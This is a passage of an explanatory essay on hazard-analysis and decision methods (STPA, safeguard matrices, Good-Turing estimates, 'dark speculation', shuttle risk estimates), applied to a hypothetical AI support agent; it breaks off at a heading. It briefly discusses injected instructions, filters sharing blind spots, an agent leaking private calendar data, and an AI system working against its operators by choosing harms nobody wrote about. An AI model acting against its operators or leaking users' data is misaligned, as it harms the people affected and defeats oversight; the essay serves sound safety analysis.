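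The analyst also treats staff as controllers, and so examines human approval (B) as closely as the agent. A staff member might approve a fraudulent refund because the agent's summary left out an address change made the day before, or because it was the three-hundredth request that day. Doshi and colleagues warn that people become habituated to confirmation requests when there are too many. If staff approved everything, B's loss in an attack would be close to A's, and the company would also be paying for the approvals.

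The analysis takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, to help new analysts, who may get stuck there, and to help reviewers find gaps. Even a complete set of scenarios covers only the commands in the diagram.

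### Rules that software can enforce

STPA produces requirements such as "the agent must not reveal account details to anyone but the account holder". A company could put that requirement in the agent's instructions, but the agent might not always follow it. Doshi and colleagues want to translate such requirements into precise rules and have separate software check every action against those rules before the agent takes it.

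One example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books a medical appointment at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that mentions the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and reading the calendar, moving meetings and sending emails are its ordinary work. One proposed rule forbids emails containing data that is private from the recipient, and treats anything the agent derives from private data as at least as private. Another requires emailing every attendee directly after any change to an event.

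Doshi and colleagues divide rules into four groups. The support agent might have one of each:

- A block: account data never goes into a message to anyone except the account holder.
- A duty: a notice to the account holder follows every refund.
- A permission: the agent may give the delivery status of an order without asking staff.
- A confirmation: staff must approve any refund to a card that did not pay for the order.

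Doshi and colleagues tried this on a formal model of such an agent, using a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. Unlike a measured error rate, this result does not depend on which messages happen to arrive. However, it applies only to the model, and the software to enforce the rules in a running agent was planned but not yet built. The rules also depend on each tool correctly declaring what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. If the calendar labelled the appointment "public", the rules would not stop the email.

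### How the methods compare

According to Leveson and Thomas, whom Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite, STPA finds more causes of accidents than older methods and takes less time. Sulaman and colleagues tested the first claim on a car's collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not respond. Their FMEA of the system gave similar results to an STPA from an earlier study. The parts of a braking system behave much more predictably than a language model, so STPA could still have an advantage for AI agents. But a company whose staff already know FMEA has little reason to delay its analysis while they learn STPA.

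*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the safety frameworks published by developers of the most capable AI systems mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic way of identifying hazards, so these developers may not have had one. Mylius applied STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to a published safety argument and concluded that the method can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. He recommends that companies run a pilot study to compare STPA with their current methods.

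Mylius expects companies to object that STPA is slow, costly and subjective. On cost, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the start. This is encouraging, but the estimate was made in hindsight. On subjectivity, he argues that expert judgement may be the most appropriate method when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. Even if he is right, two teams could analyse the same agent and produce different lists. A company that can afford it could have two teams work separately and compare their results.

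### A catalogue of strategies

A company that knows its hazards still has to think of safeguards. RDOT, the catalogue of risk-reducing strategies, began with interviews with specialists in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering. Gutfraind found that both groups relied on layers of defence, robust design and resilience under uncertainty. He then searched books, articles and his own experience for more strategies, and kept those he found in at least two fields. The original paper groups the strategies into six categories.

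| Category | Strategies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal procedures and algorithms | 42 | An experienced operator evaluates every new one |
| Structural design | 39 | A cheap part breaks first and protects an expensive one |
| Reaction to events | 10 | A device automatically contains a fault |
| Adversaries | 11 | A false impression leads an opponent into a mistake |
| Decisions in several stages | 9 | Designers build prototypes to learn about a product |
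| Profit from uncertainty | 8 | A firm buys an option that gains value if things go well |

The counts add up to 119, more than the number of strategies, because some strategies belong to more than one category. Gutfraind and Bier use the first five categories for LLM-based systems and leave out the sixth. The strategies range from fail-safe design to bluffing. The catalogue doesn't show how much harm each one prevents, though a strategy that appears in two fields has probably been useful to somebody.

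Gutfraind and Bier narrow the choice of strategies by considering how much harm a failure could do, what resources the project has and whether it has adversaries. A reporting tool that cannot alter data and that only trained staff use needs little beyond sound structural design, such as access limits. Reactive strategies suit software that can detect a problem in time to act on it. For complex or valuable systems, they recommend adding formal hazard analysis, monitoring after release and an incident response team. A system that outsiders or dishonest employees might attack also needs some of the adversarial strategies.

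The support agent moves money, serves the public and attracts attackers, so every category is relevant, though a lack of resources might rule some out. Gutfraind and Bier say these criteria reduce the catalogue to a few dozen strategies, which is still more than most companies could adopt.

### Choosing a set of safeguards

Gutfraind suggests making the final choice with a risk and control matrix, a grid with a row for each risk and a column for each safeguard. The company ticks a cell if the safeguard acts on the risk, then looks for the cheapest set of safeguards with at least one tick in every row. Mathematicians call this a minimum set cover problem. In the following grid for the support agent, "checked sources" means the agent answers only from documents staff have verified, and "staged rollout" means the company releases the agent to a few customers first. The costs are invented.

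| Risk | Checked sources | Permission limits | Filters | Human approval | Staged rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: false answers | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| R2: data leaks | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| R3: injected instructions | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| R4: unauthorised transactions | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No safeguard acts on more than two of the four risks, so the company needs at least two safeguards. Permission limits and staged rollout are the only pair that covers all four risks, and together they cost 7. Any larger set would cost at least 8, the total for the three cheapest safeguards.

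Gutfraind advises reviewing the computed answer, because constraints that nobody wrote down may make it infeasible. The ticks need even more review. Although the grid contains no probabilities, each tick is a judgement that a safeguard works well enough to count, and it treats partial protection as complete. For example, staged rollout protects only weakly against injected instructions. Early attacks reach few customers and the company can learn from them, but an attacker can avoid this safeguard by waiting for the full release. If the company removes staged rollout's tick for injected instructions, the cheapest cover becomes checked sources, permission limits and filters, at a cost of 8.

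### Layers of defence

If the company requires only one safeguard per risk, a single failure can leave a risk unprotected. *Defence in depth* means placing several safeguards between a hazard and a loss, so that one can fail without causing the loss. To have at least two safeguards against every risk, the company has to buy all five, which raises the cost from 7 to 16. Checked sources and staged rollout are the only two that act on false answers, permission limits and filters are the only two that act on data leaks, and unauthorised transactions require human approval as well as permission limits.

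It may be worth buying a second layer of protection for the most worrying risk alone. If that risk is injected instructions, then checked sources, filters and human approval cover it twice and the other risks once, at a cost of 9. The cheapest set that covers each risk once, permission limits and staged rollout, includes none of these safeguards. A company that bought that set first and added filters later would pay 10 in total.

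Another layer adds less protection if it tends to fail when the others do. Suppose that three filters each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If the filters use the same language model and have the same blind spots, as many as one in ten could get through, the same as with a single filter. This supports Gutfraind and Bier's advice to use different kinds of filter. It also means that two ticks in the same row of the grid can represent much less protection than they appear to.

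Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can introduce new kinds of failure, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In the support agent, a filter that blocks messages containing passwords might also block a customer trying to report a stolen one. Staff who know that a filter has already checked a request may read it less carefully.

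They reply that engineers often take a prototype through several rounds, refining the safeguards until they complement each other without needless overlap. This should work for the blocked customer, because a trial with a few hundred people would probably reveal the problem. The reply is less convincing for failures that require a rare combination of events, which may never occur in a prototype. STPA can help with some of those, since an analyst can put each safeguard in the control structure and look for unsafe actions it might take. But each added layer makes that analysis longer, which is a reason to add layers only for risks that are serious enough.

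### Measurable stand-ins for safety

Designers sometimes have to decide how much protection to add. In Gutfraind's example, the designers of an uncrewed spaceship want as much cargo space as possible but are considering shielding to protect the electronics from solar flares. They can't easily estimate how much the shielding would reduce the risk to the mission, but they can measure how much radiation it stops and compare designs on both cargo space and shielding.

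In general, the designers look for the design x that does best on

K₁(x), …, K_p(x), L₁(x), …, L_q(x)

within limits on things such as cost and weight. The K's measure performance, and the L's are measurable stand-ins for safety. Usually no design is best on every measure, so they first discard any design that another one matches or beats on all of them. Suppose that the company has four designs for the support agent, with these invented figures.

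| Design | Requests settled without staff | Most that one session can pay out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $5,000 |
| 2 | 85% | $500 |
| 3 | 80% | $800 |
| 4 | 60% | $200 |

Design 2 is better than design 3 on both measures, so design 3 can be eliminated. Moving from design 1 to design 2 sends another 5% of requests to staff and lowers the maximum payout by $4,500. Moving from design 2 to design 4 sends another 25% to staff and lowers the maximum payout by only $300. The knee heuristic, a rule of thumb that Gutfraind mentions, is to stop where further gains on one measure start to require much larger sacrifices on another, which here is at design 2.

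The method works only if the stand-in measure reflects the harm it represents. Physics explains how shielding electronics from radiation reduces damage to them. The maximum payout is a reasonable stand-in for theft, but it doesn't measure the risk of false answers or leaked addresses. A company that optimised only this figure might choose a design with strict payment limits and open access to customer records. Adding a measure for each known hazard would reduce this problem, but it would also leave more designs that no other design beats across all the measures.

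### The Amazon chatbot

In *Sustainability-focused Generative AI Risk Mitigation Strategies*, Shi and Gutfraind (2025) report using the catalogue on a working LLM-based system, an internal Amazon chatbot that answers employees' questions about sustainability from a curated set of documents. They reviewed 111 strategies, found that the project already used 34, and judged another 17 to be unused but highly promising.

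The team already used 34 of the strategies, which suggests that software teams arrive at many of them without a catalogue. The catalogue's contribution would therefore lie mainly in the 17 that were new to the team. Some of the matches were loose. In the catalogue, "Grow the funnel" means making more attempts to get more successes, but staff matched it to demonstrations and training sessions for users. They matched testing hypotheses by experiment to a set of test questions. The judgements came from the team's own staff in one organisation, and Shi and Gutfraind acknowledge that staff biases may have affected them. Gutfraind also compiled the catalogue.

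The study did not measure whether the changes reduced failures. It shows sample answers from before and after the changes, colour-coded by quality. Shi and Gutfraind modified these from the chatbot's real answers for illustration. On a question about recycled magnets, adding a sustainability knowledge base produced a better answer than adding instructions to the prompt, but one question is not enough to show how often either change helps. Gutfraind and Bier point out that the study also left out attacks.

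Shi and Gutfraind say that RDOT is most effective when combined with quantitative measures of how well its strategies work. These measures would not be hard to collect for common errors. The team could ask the chatbot the same few hundred questions before and after each change and count the false answers. Until someone does this, the evidence for the catalogue is that practitioners found it a useful source of ideas.

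### Language models as analysts

Much of the work in these methods is drawing up long lists, which a language model can do quickly. Gutfraind and Bier give a model the catalogue and a detailed description of a project, and ask it which strategies could reduce the risk to each component. They find this especially useful for strategies that software engineers do not know well. The raw output is usually infeasible or too complicated, so an engineer has to pick the good ideas and combine them into a workable design. Gutfraind also tried the approach on invented systems, such as a mining installation in space, so that the model could not repeat a solution from its training data. The suggestions were plausible and useful, but "invariably superficial and infeasible".

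In STPA, a language model can draft the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the control diagram of an aircraft's braking system and asked for 50 of each. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. They judged 49 of the 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

The second result is less impressive than it looks, because 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards from other systems in the handbook, which were also in the prompt. One described a satellite communication error that prevents the collection of scientific data, which doesn't help someone analysing aircraft brakes. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful, so only 27 scenarios were both useful and free of these stray hazards. Raeisdanaei and colleagues note that the handbook may have been in the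 model's training data. They also cite earlier studies in which about half or less of a model's output was correct. None of these scores measures how many hazards the model missed, which matters more for safety than how many of its suggestions were good.

Models may be more useful for checking people's work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked the model which hazards in the handbook's examples could lead to which losses. It proposed some links that the handbook did not have. At least one was clearly right, the link between the hazard of exposing a bystander to radiation and the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". An engineer can check a suggestion like this in a few seconds, and a wrong one does little damage.

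*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools go wrong. A model may cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Often nobody records which prompt and model produced an entry. Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own analysis tool and derived 29 rules for it. Of these, 21 concern the content of an analysis, and adding them to the model's prompt raised the average safety score on a set of adversarial tests from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest produced no comparable improvement.

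The results also depend on the strength of the model. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of stronger models recovered 18 of the 21 rules about content and all eight of the other rules, while a weaker pair recovered 12 of the content rules and three of the others. These counts come from a program that searches the text for set patterns. Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, and an engineer would have to read all of them.

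To stop the model from skipping cases, the tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that combination does not apply. But the model also writes the list of controllers and commands, without any slots to guide it, so any command it omits never gets a slot.

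## Methods for outcomes nobody has listed

The support-agent table has three columns because the company thought of three kinds of year. Suppose someone then points out that abusive people could use the agent to harass former partners, by redirecting their orders or getting it to hint at their new address. This possibility adds a fourth column to the table. The harm would fall on a third party who never spoke to the agent, and the company would pay for it in compensation and lawsuits.

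| Option | Benign use | Odd inputs | Attack | Harm to a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full autonomy | 100 | 20 | −500 | −2,000 |
| B: human approval | 60 | 40 | −50 | −300 |
| C: no deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best payoff in each column, and picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Before the new column was added, the largest regrets were 500 for A, 50 for B and 100 for C, so the rule picked B. The new column raises them to 2,000 for A and 300 for B and leaves C at 100, so the rule now picks C. Equal weighting also switches to C, because B's average falls from 17 to −62.5. The harassers were just as likely before anyone mentioned them, so these rules had picked B only because the list was incomplete.

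A HAZOP or STPA study might have found the fourth column, since both are ways to lengthen the list, but there could still be a fifth. Even without identifying it, the company can compare some of its options. B works like A except that staff check the consequential actions, so most unlisted harms would probably be no worse under B than under A. That is a reason to prefer B to A, although the approval step could bring harms of its own, such as staff misusing the account details they see. This reasoning doesn't help the company choose between B and C, which would go wrong in quite different ways.

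### An entry for "something else"

Kaplan and Garrick dealt with an incomplete list by adding a row called "other". The economist G. L. S. Shackle had considered the same device in the 1950s and called it a "residual hypothesis". According to *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026), Shackle thought it an "insidious fallacy" that such an entry could solve the problem by itself, because nobody knows what probability to give it.

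The difficulty is that probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the company reserves 2% for "something else" and divides the other 98% among benign use, odd inputs and attack. It then discovers the harassment problem and judges it 5% likely. The reserve covers only two of the five percentage points. The other three have to come from the listed states, as does anything the company uses to refill the reserve. Derbyshire warns that such revisions can leave important scenarios with probabilities so low that policymakers pay them little attention.

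People also tend to make the reserve too small. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the diagram left out several major causes, people, including car mechanics, raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than the combined probability of the missing causes.

A single reserve may also be wrong for some of the options. Shackle was interested in decisions that change what can happen next, as when a firm launches a product and its competitors respond in ways nobody had considered. Derbyshire gives the example of financial regulators, who close off one risk and see it return in another form as banks look for ways around the rule. If the company releases an agent that can change orders, it gives harassers a new tool. "Something else" is then more likely under A than under C,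 so the company needs a separate guess for each option.

An analyst also has to guess how much harm an unlisted outcome would cause. This is harder than estimating its probability, for which the analyst can at least check how often past lists turned out to be incomplete. The harm has no natural upper limit, and the average harm from earlier surprises could be a poor guide to the next one.

### Potential surprise

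Shackle's alternative was to ask how surprised a person would be if an outcome happened. His scale of potential surprise runs from zero, for an outcome the person considers perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one they consider impossible. The values do not have to add up to a fixed total, so several rival outcomes can all have zero surprise. The surprise at "either this or that" is the smaller of the two outcomes' values.

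The company could assign zero to benign use, odd inputs, attack and "something else". When it discovers the harassment problem, it might assign that a low value and leave the other values unchanged. It never has to reduce the uncertainty assigned to one outcome to add another, which Derbyshire regards as a key benefit of the theory for risk analysis.

The drawback is that the company cannot use surprise values to calculate an average outcome for each option. Shackle instead had the decision-maker pick the gain and the loss for each option that most command attention, given their size and how surprising they would be. For A these might be a gain of 100 and a loss of 2,000, and for B a gain of 60 and a loss of 300. The company must then decide whether an extra gain of 40 that would surprise nobody makes up for an extra loss of 1,700 that would be mildly surprising. It has no more guidance on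 this than it had in choosing a weight for Hurwicz's rule.

The scale can also hide differences that affect which option is better. An attack might surprise nobody whether its probability is 5% or 40%, yet with the original three columns, A has the higher average payoff at 5% and B has the higher one at 40%. Potential surprise is therefore useful for recording that a list is incomplete, but it is a poor way to compare options once the company has any evidence about frequencies. Risk analysts also have little experience with it. Derbyshire searched the journal *Risk Analysis* and found only two earlier papers that mentioned Shackle or his theory, both of which he had written or co-written. He found none in three other journals on risk and safety.

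### Keeping the old ratios

A company that prefers to use probabilities needs a way to revise them when a new outcome turns up. Bayes' rule can rule out states on the list and redistribute their probability among the rest, but it cannot add a state or raise a probability from zero.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for when the list of possibilities grows. Their examples cover several kinds of discovery. Europeans who sailed to America encountered a new outcome, syphilis. The inventors of sound recording created a new possible action. In Panama, people discovered a link between things they already knew about. French doctors had stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

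Their rule is that the old probabilities keep their ratios. If the new outcome gets probability q, then

new probability of an old state = (1 − q) × its old probability

Suppose the company had put the probability of an attack at 5% and, as before, expected odd inputs in one out of five years without an attack. It now puts the probability of harm to a third party at 10%.

| State | Old probability | New probability |
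|---|---|---|
| Benign use | 0.76 | 0.684 |
| Odd inputs | 0.19 | 0.171 |
| Attack | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Harm to a third party | not on the list | 0.1 |

After the discovery, benign use is still four times as likely as odd inputs. The average payoff of A falls from 54.8 to about −151, and that of B falls from 50.7 to about 16. The company therefore chooses B, although it would have chosen A before the discovery.

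The rule follows from a condition about choices. Karni and Vierø require that if two options have identical results in every newly discovered state, the discovery should not change which of the two a person prefers. If the person also maximises expected utility, and the discovery does not change their attitude to gambles with known odds, the ratios between the probabilities of the old states must stay the same. When someone discovers a new option instead of a new outcome, each old state splits into several finer ones, and the total probabilities of these groups keep the old ratios.

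The theory doesn't determine the 10%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't provide starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the company still needs the number. With these payoffs, A is best if q is below about 0.24%, B is best from there to about 14.5%, and C is best above that. The company doesn't have to defend exactly 10%, because 1% would also lead it to choose B. To justify full autonomy, though, it would have to show that the new harm happens less often than about once in 400 years.

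Several philosophers deny that the ratios should always stay the same. Suppose the company had seen strange questions about old orders in its trial logs and had counted them as innocent odd inputs. Once it knows about harassment, it may suspect that harassers asked some of them. It would then shift probability from odd inputs to harassment without changing the probability of benign use. In a talk based on joint work with the philosopher Katie Steele, Stefánsson argued that the rule does not fit every case and defended a more restricted one. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to counterexamples by Anna Mahtani with a two-stage procedure. A person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their probabilities to the revised set. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original theory so that a discovery can also rule out states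 that a person used to think possible.

This dispute matters much less to the company than the size of q. If the company took the whole 10% from odd inputs, the average payoffs would be about −147 for A and 17 for B, almost the same as under the ratio rule.

### Expecting to discover something

Under the ratio rule, a person treats the current list as complete until it proves incomplete. Someone whose lists have proved incomplete several times should expect it to happen again. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory to people who expect further discoveries. They added an outcome called "none of the above", which has its own probability and value to the decision-maker.

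One example is a choice between two drugs. Each may succeed, fail, or have a side effect that nobody has thought of. These three results for each drug make nine combinations, of which only four contain no unknown result. One drug has been in use for some time, while the other is new and did better in tests. A patient who considers only those four combinations would choose the new drug, but a patient who worries about unknown side effects might well choose the old one.

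Karni and Vierø try to give meaning to the value of an unknown outcome by inferring it from people's choices between bets. These bets must be possible to settle, and nobody can deliver an unknown consequence if none is discovered. They therefore let people bet on receiving one only in states where a discovery happens, because the consequence will then be definite.

Suppose the company thinks that an unlisted outcome has a 4% chance of happening in a year under A, 1% under B and none under C, and keeps its earlier averages of 54.8 and 50.7 for years in which nothing unlisted happens. If v is the value of the unlisted outcome, the options are worth

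A: 52.6 + 0.04v

B: 50.2 + 0.01v

C: 0

B is the best option for any v between about −5,000 and −80. A manager who can't say how bad a surprise would be may still be willing to say that v is in that range. But the range depends on the 4% and the 1%, which are guesses.

A discovery can also raise or lower the number of further discoveries a person expects, and the theory allows for both. Karni and Vierø point out that when explorers mapped a region of the Earth, less of the planet remained unknown. When scientists discovered atoms and the structure of DNA, they learned that they had been ignorant of more than they had supposed. A company that had thought only about its customers until someone mentioned harassment should probably expect to find more harms to people who aren't its customers.

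In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) start from a related puzzle. People cannot control which possibilities occur to them, and each new one surprises them, yet they seem to learn which situations are likely to produce surprises. A company may know from experience that it discovers more problems in the first months of a new kind of product than in the fifth year of an old one. It can act on that knowledge without guessing what the problems will be, for instance by starting with an option it can change later.

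At the original probabilities, A is worth only 4.1 units a year more than B, so running the agent with human approval for the first three months loses about 1 unit on average. A harm as bad as the harassment would do 1,700 units more damage under A than under B. The trial is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 in 1,700 chance of revealing such a harm in time to prevent that extra damage.

### Failures that testers have seen only once

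Test records contain some evidence about how likely a new kind of failure is. The method for extracting it comes from Alan Turing's wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / total number of failures

If testers record 500 failures of an AI support agent, and 25 of those are each the only example of their type, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 25/500, or 5%.

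This works because the last of the 500 failures could be of a new type only if it was the sole example of its type, and 25 of the 500 failures were the sole examples of theirs. If the failures were equally likely to arrive in any order, the chance that the last one was of a new type is therefore 5%, and the chance for failure number 501 should be about the same. The estimate has a margin of error. If ten types had turned up exactly twice, for example, a standard approximation gives a 95% range from about 2.4% to 7.6%.

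This is the chance that any one failure will be of a new type. If the agent fails in one conversation out of 200, a new type should turn up about once in 4,000 conversations at first, and less often as the list grows. A company with a million conversations a year would still have an incomplete list after 500 failures.

The argument about order again assumes exchangeability, so the next failure has to come from the same source as the earlier ones. Testers who look for unusual failures produce a different mixture of failures than customers do. Failures from a trial with real customers would be better, but a trial limited to the company's own employees would probably include no harassers. If an adversary adapts, the estimate could be far too low.

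The estimate also depends on what the testers count as a type. If they filed all 25 single examples under "misuse", no type would have just one example, and the estimate would fall to zero. If they treated every different wording as a new type, it would rise to nearly 100%. They need to define the categories before they count, and make them narrow enough that two failures of the same type would need the same repair.

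The estimate does not measure severity. The 5% is the same whether the next new type is a misspelt name or the exposure of someone in hiding. A company can use the estimate to decide whether to keep testing, but not to fill in the payoffs of a fourth column.

Software engineers have found uses for the method. In 2018, Marcel Böhme proposed that they treat fuzzing, in which a program feeds software a huge number of generated inputs to make it fail, as ecologists treat the search for new species. In 2021, he and two colleagues found that the usual estimates of the remaining risk were much too low for fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs and steer towards new behaviour. People who test language models by attacking them work in a similar way, so estimates based on their records may well be too low too. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*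 addresses the question of remaining risk for AI systems.

### Dark speculation

Counting works for failures common enough to turn up in tests. For AI catastrophes, Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure they call dark speculation, which runs in rounds of three steps. They sort possible events into those that people have observed, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. They aim to imagine events in the third group before they happen.

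1. Writers produce a detailed story of one catastrophe, with the people and machines involved, what each of them does, and the result.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The organisers combine these figures with estimates for events that have already happened, publish the total, and ask for another story.

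American terrorism insurance is a partial precedent. Under a government programme, insurers receive an exact description of an invented attack and estimate how much they would lose. Because they mainly estimate losses, their experience is less relevant to estimating frequencies, which is harder.

Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. The total loss up to time t is

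X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one event. Events arrive independently at a constant average rate, so the average yearly loss is that rate multiplied by the average loss per event. Suppose the company has records of similar agents that show one attack in ten years, and two rounds of speculation have added two imagined harms. For full autonomy, the figures might be as follows.

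| Event | Times a year | Average loss | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (observed) | 0.1 | 500 | 50 |
| Harassment of a third party (imagined) | 0.02 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Cancelled order leaves a patient without medicine (imagined) | 0.05 | 300 | 15 |
| Total | | | 105 |

An analyst who relied on history would probably still notice some of the imagined risk. If the analyst noticed 20% of it, the estimate would be 50 + 11 = 61, which is 44 below the speculative estimate. Carpenter and colleagues prove that the shortfall always equals the unnoticed share of the imagined losses, here 80% of 55. They also prove that such an analyst underestimates how much losses vary.

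They call the shortfall a bias, but they measure it against their own estimate, not the true loss. Suppose the underwriters' figures for the two imagined harms are ten times the true values. If there are no other harms, the true average is then 55.5 a year. The speculative estimate is 49.5 too high and the historical estimate only 5.5 too high, yet by the proof's measure the historical estimate is still 44 too low. In this example, the historical estimate is closer to the true average whenever the underwriters' figures are more than about two thirds too high.

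Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but in that part of the model they assume the errors average out to zero. They also say that even biased speculation is better than none for evaluating risk if it produces new scenarios. Such speculation lengthens the list of scenarios, but it can make the risk estimate worse, as the example shows.

The main reason to separate the writers from the underwriters is to guard against exaggeration. A writer has to make a catastrophe vivid and may then find it hard to call it improbable. Underwriters who took no part in the writing can say that a terrifying story will almost never happen. The separation helps only if the underwriters are sceptical. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who share the writers' alarm. One inflated estimate could then push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban a product,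 a mistake that an analyst who never speculated might avoid.

Carpenter and colleagues expect fuller stories to make the loss estimates more precise, but each added detail makes the exact story less probable. If the harassment story takes place in one town on one day, its frequency is close to zero, but the company needs the frequency of all harassment of that kind. Writers therefore have to say how wide a class of events each story represents. The classes must not overlap, or the total will count some losses twice.

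The remaining assumptions are also doubtful for AI. Attacks may come in clusters after someone finds a new weakness, and damage to a power grid can spread to transport and finance. Carpenter and colleagues think the model could accommodate such links. They also worry that criminals might learn from the stories, and that an AI system working against its operators might choose harms that nobody had written about. This is a reason to keep some stories secret, though fewer people can then check them. The total also leaves out the unimagined group, and an analyst who has completed many rounds may become overconfident and underestimate what remains in it.

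In the model, speculation is most useful in the early rounds, and the organisers should continue for as long as another story is worth the effort. It is hard to know when to stop, because a story's value depends on what it will reveal, which they cannot know in advance. They could watch for repetition. If most of the recent stories resemble earlier ones, that team is running out of ideas, although a different team might not be. Carpenter and colleagues present a theory but have not tested the procedure, and they say the best way to find out whether it has any value is to try it.

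A story can help a company that distrusts the underwriters' figures. Carpenter and colleagues want stories to include a point at which a different action would have prevented the harm. In the harassment story, that point might be when the agent accepts a new delivery address. The company could set the order software to hold every such change for a day and notify the account holder through the contact details on file. The delay would protect people in the same way whether harassers strike once in ten years or once in a thousand.

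## Are estimated probabilities good enough to decide by?

Unlike the one-day hold on address changes, an expensive safeguard is hard to justify without at least a rough estimate of how often the problem it guards against would occur. The company then needs to know how far to trust an estimate of something rare. Engineers in spaceflight, nuclear power and the chemical industry have made such estimates for decades, and some can now be checked against the accidents that have happened since.

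### Two losses in 135 flights

When the Space Shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to the space-history site collectSPACE. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman criticized the managers' figure, Big Think reports. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, which made two losses in the program's 135 missions.

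The last four rows of this table are predictions by several analysts, collected in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

| Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses to expect in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
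| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| Two limited PRAs | 1 in 131 and 1 in 234 | 1.0 and 0.6 |
| Full PRAs | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million, so the record is enough to reject their figure. But it fits a wide range of other figures. If the risk of loss was 1 in 234 per flight, there was an 11% chance of two or more losses, and if it was 1 in 35, there was a 26% chance of two or fewer. Even after 135 flights and 14 deaths, risks nearly seven times apart are both plausible. The comparison is also rough, because the shuttle changed over the years and the later PRAs described a safer vehicle.

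NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to estimate what the risk had been at each stage. Benjamin and colleagues report an estimate of about 1 in 12 for the first flight. They then removed the lessons of the two accidents from the same model to see what a detailed PRA would have predicted without them. Before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the risk estimated with hindsight was about five times that prediction. However, the hindsight estimate is itself the output of a PRA.

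*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), NASA's retrospective study, reports that the shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after accidents had made those causes obvious. Benjamin and colleagues say that NASA raised the total risk by about 80% when it changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank, following an order to stop using Freon.

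They suggest adding a margin for risks that a probabilistic risk assessment omits or underrates. For a new system built from familiar technology without much time pressure, the margin would be about equal to the calculated risk. It would rise to about four times the calculated risk if the technology is new, time is short and schedule matters as much as safety, and to as much as nine times in extreme cases. They would drop the margin after 125 flights with a steady record.

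Suppose the company with the support agent estimates a 2% chance of an attack next year. Adding a margin of four times the estimate raises it to 10%, which is above the 5.9% at which human approval becomes better than full autonomy. An estimate of 1% would rise to only 5%, so full autonomy would remain the better choice. The size of these margins is based mostly on rockets, whose engineers removed each cause of failure after it appeared, but an adaptive adversary may find new causes as fast as the company removes old ones.

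### Core melts, and what PRA found first

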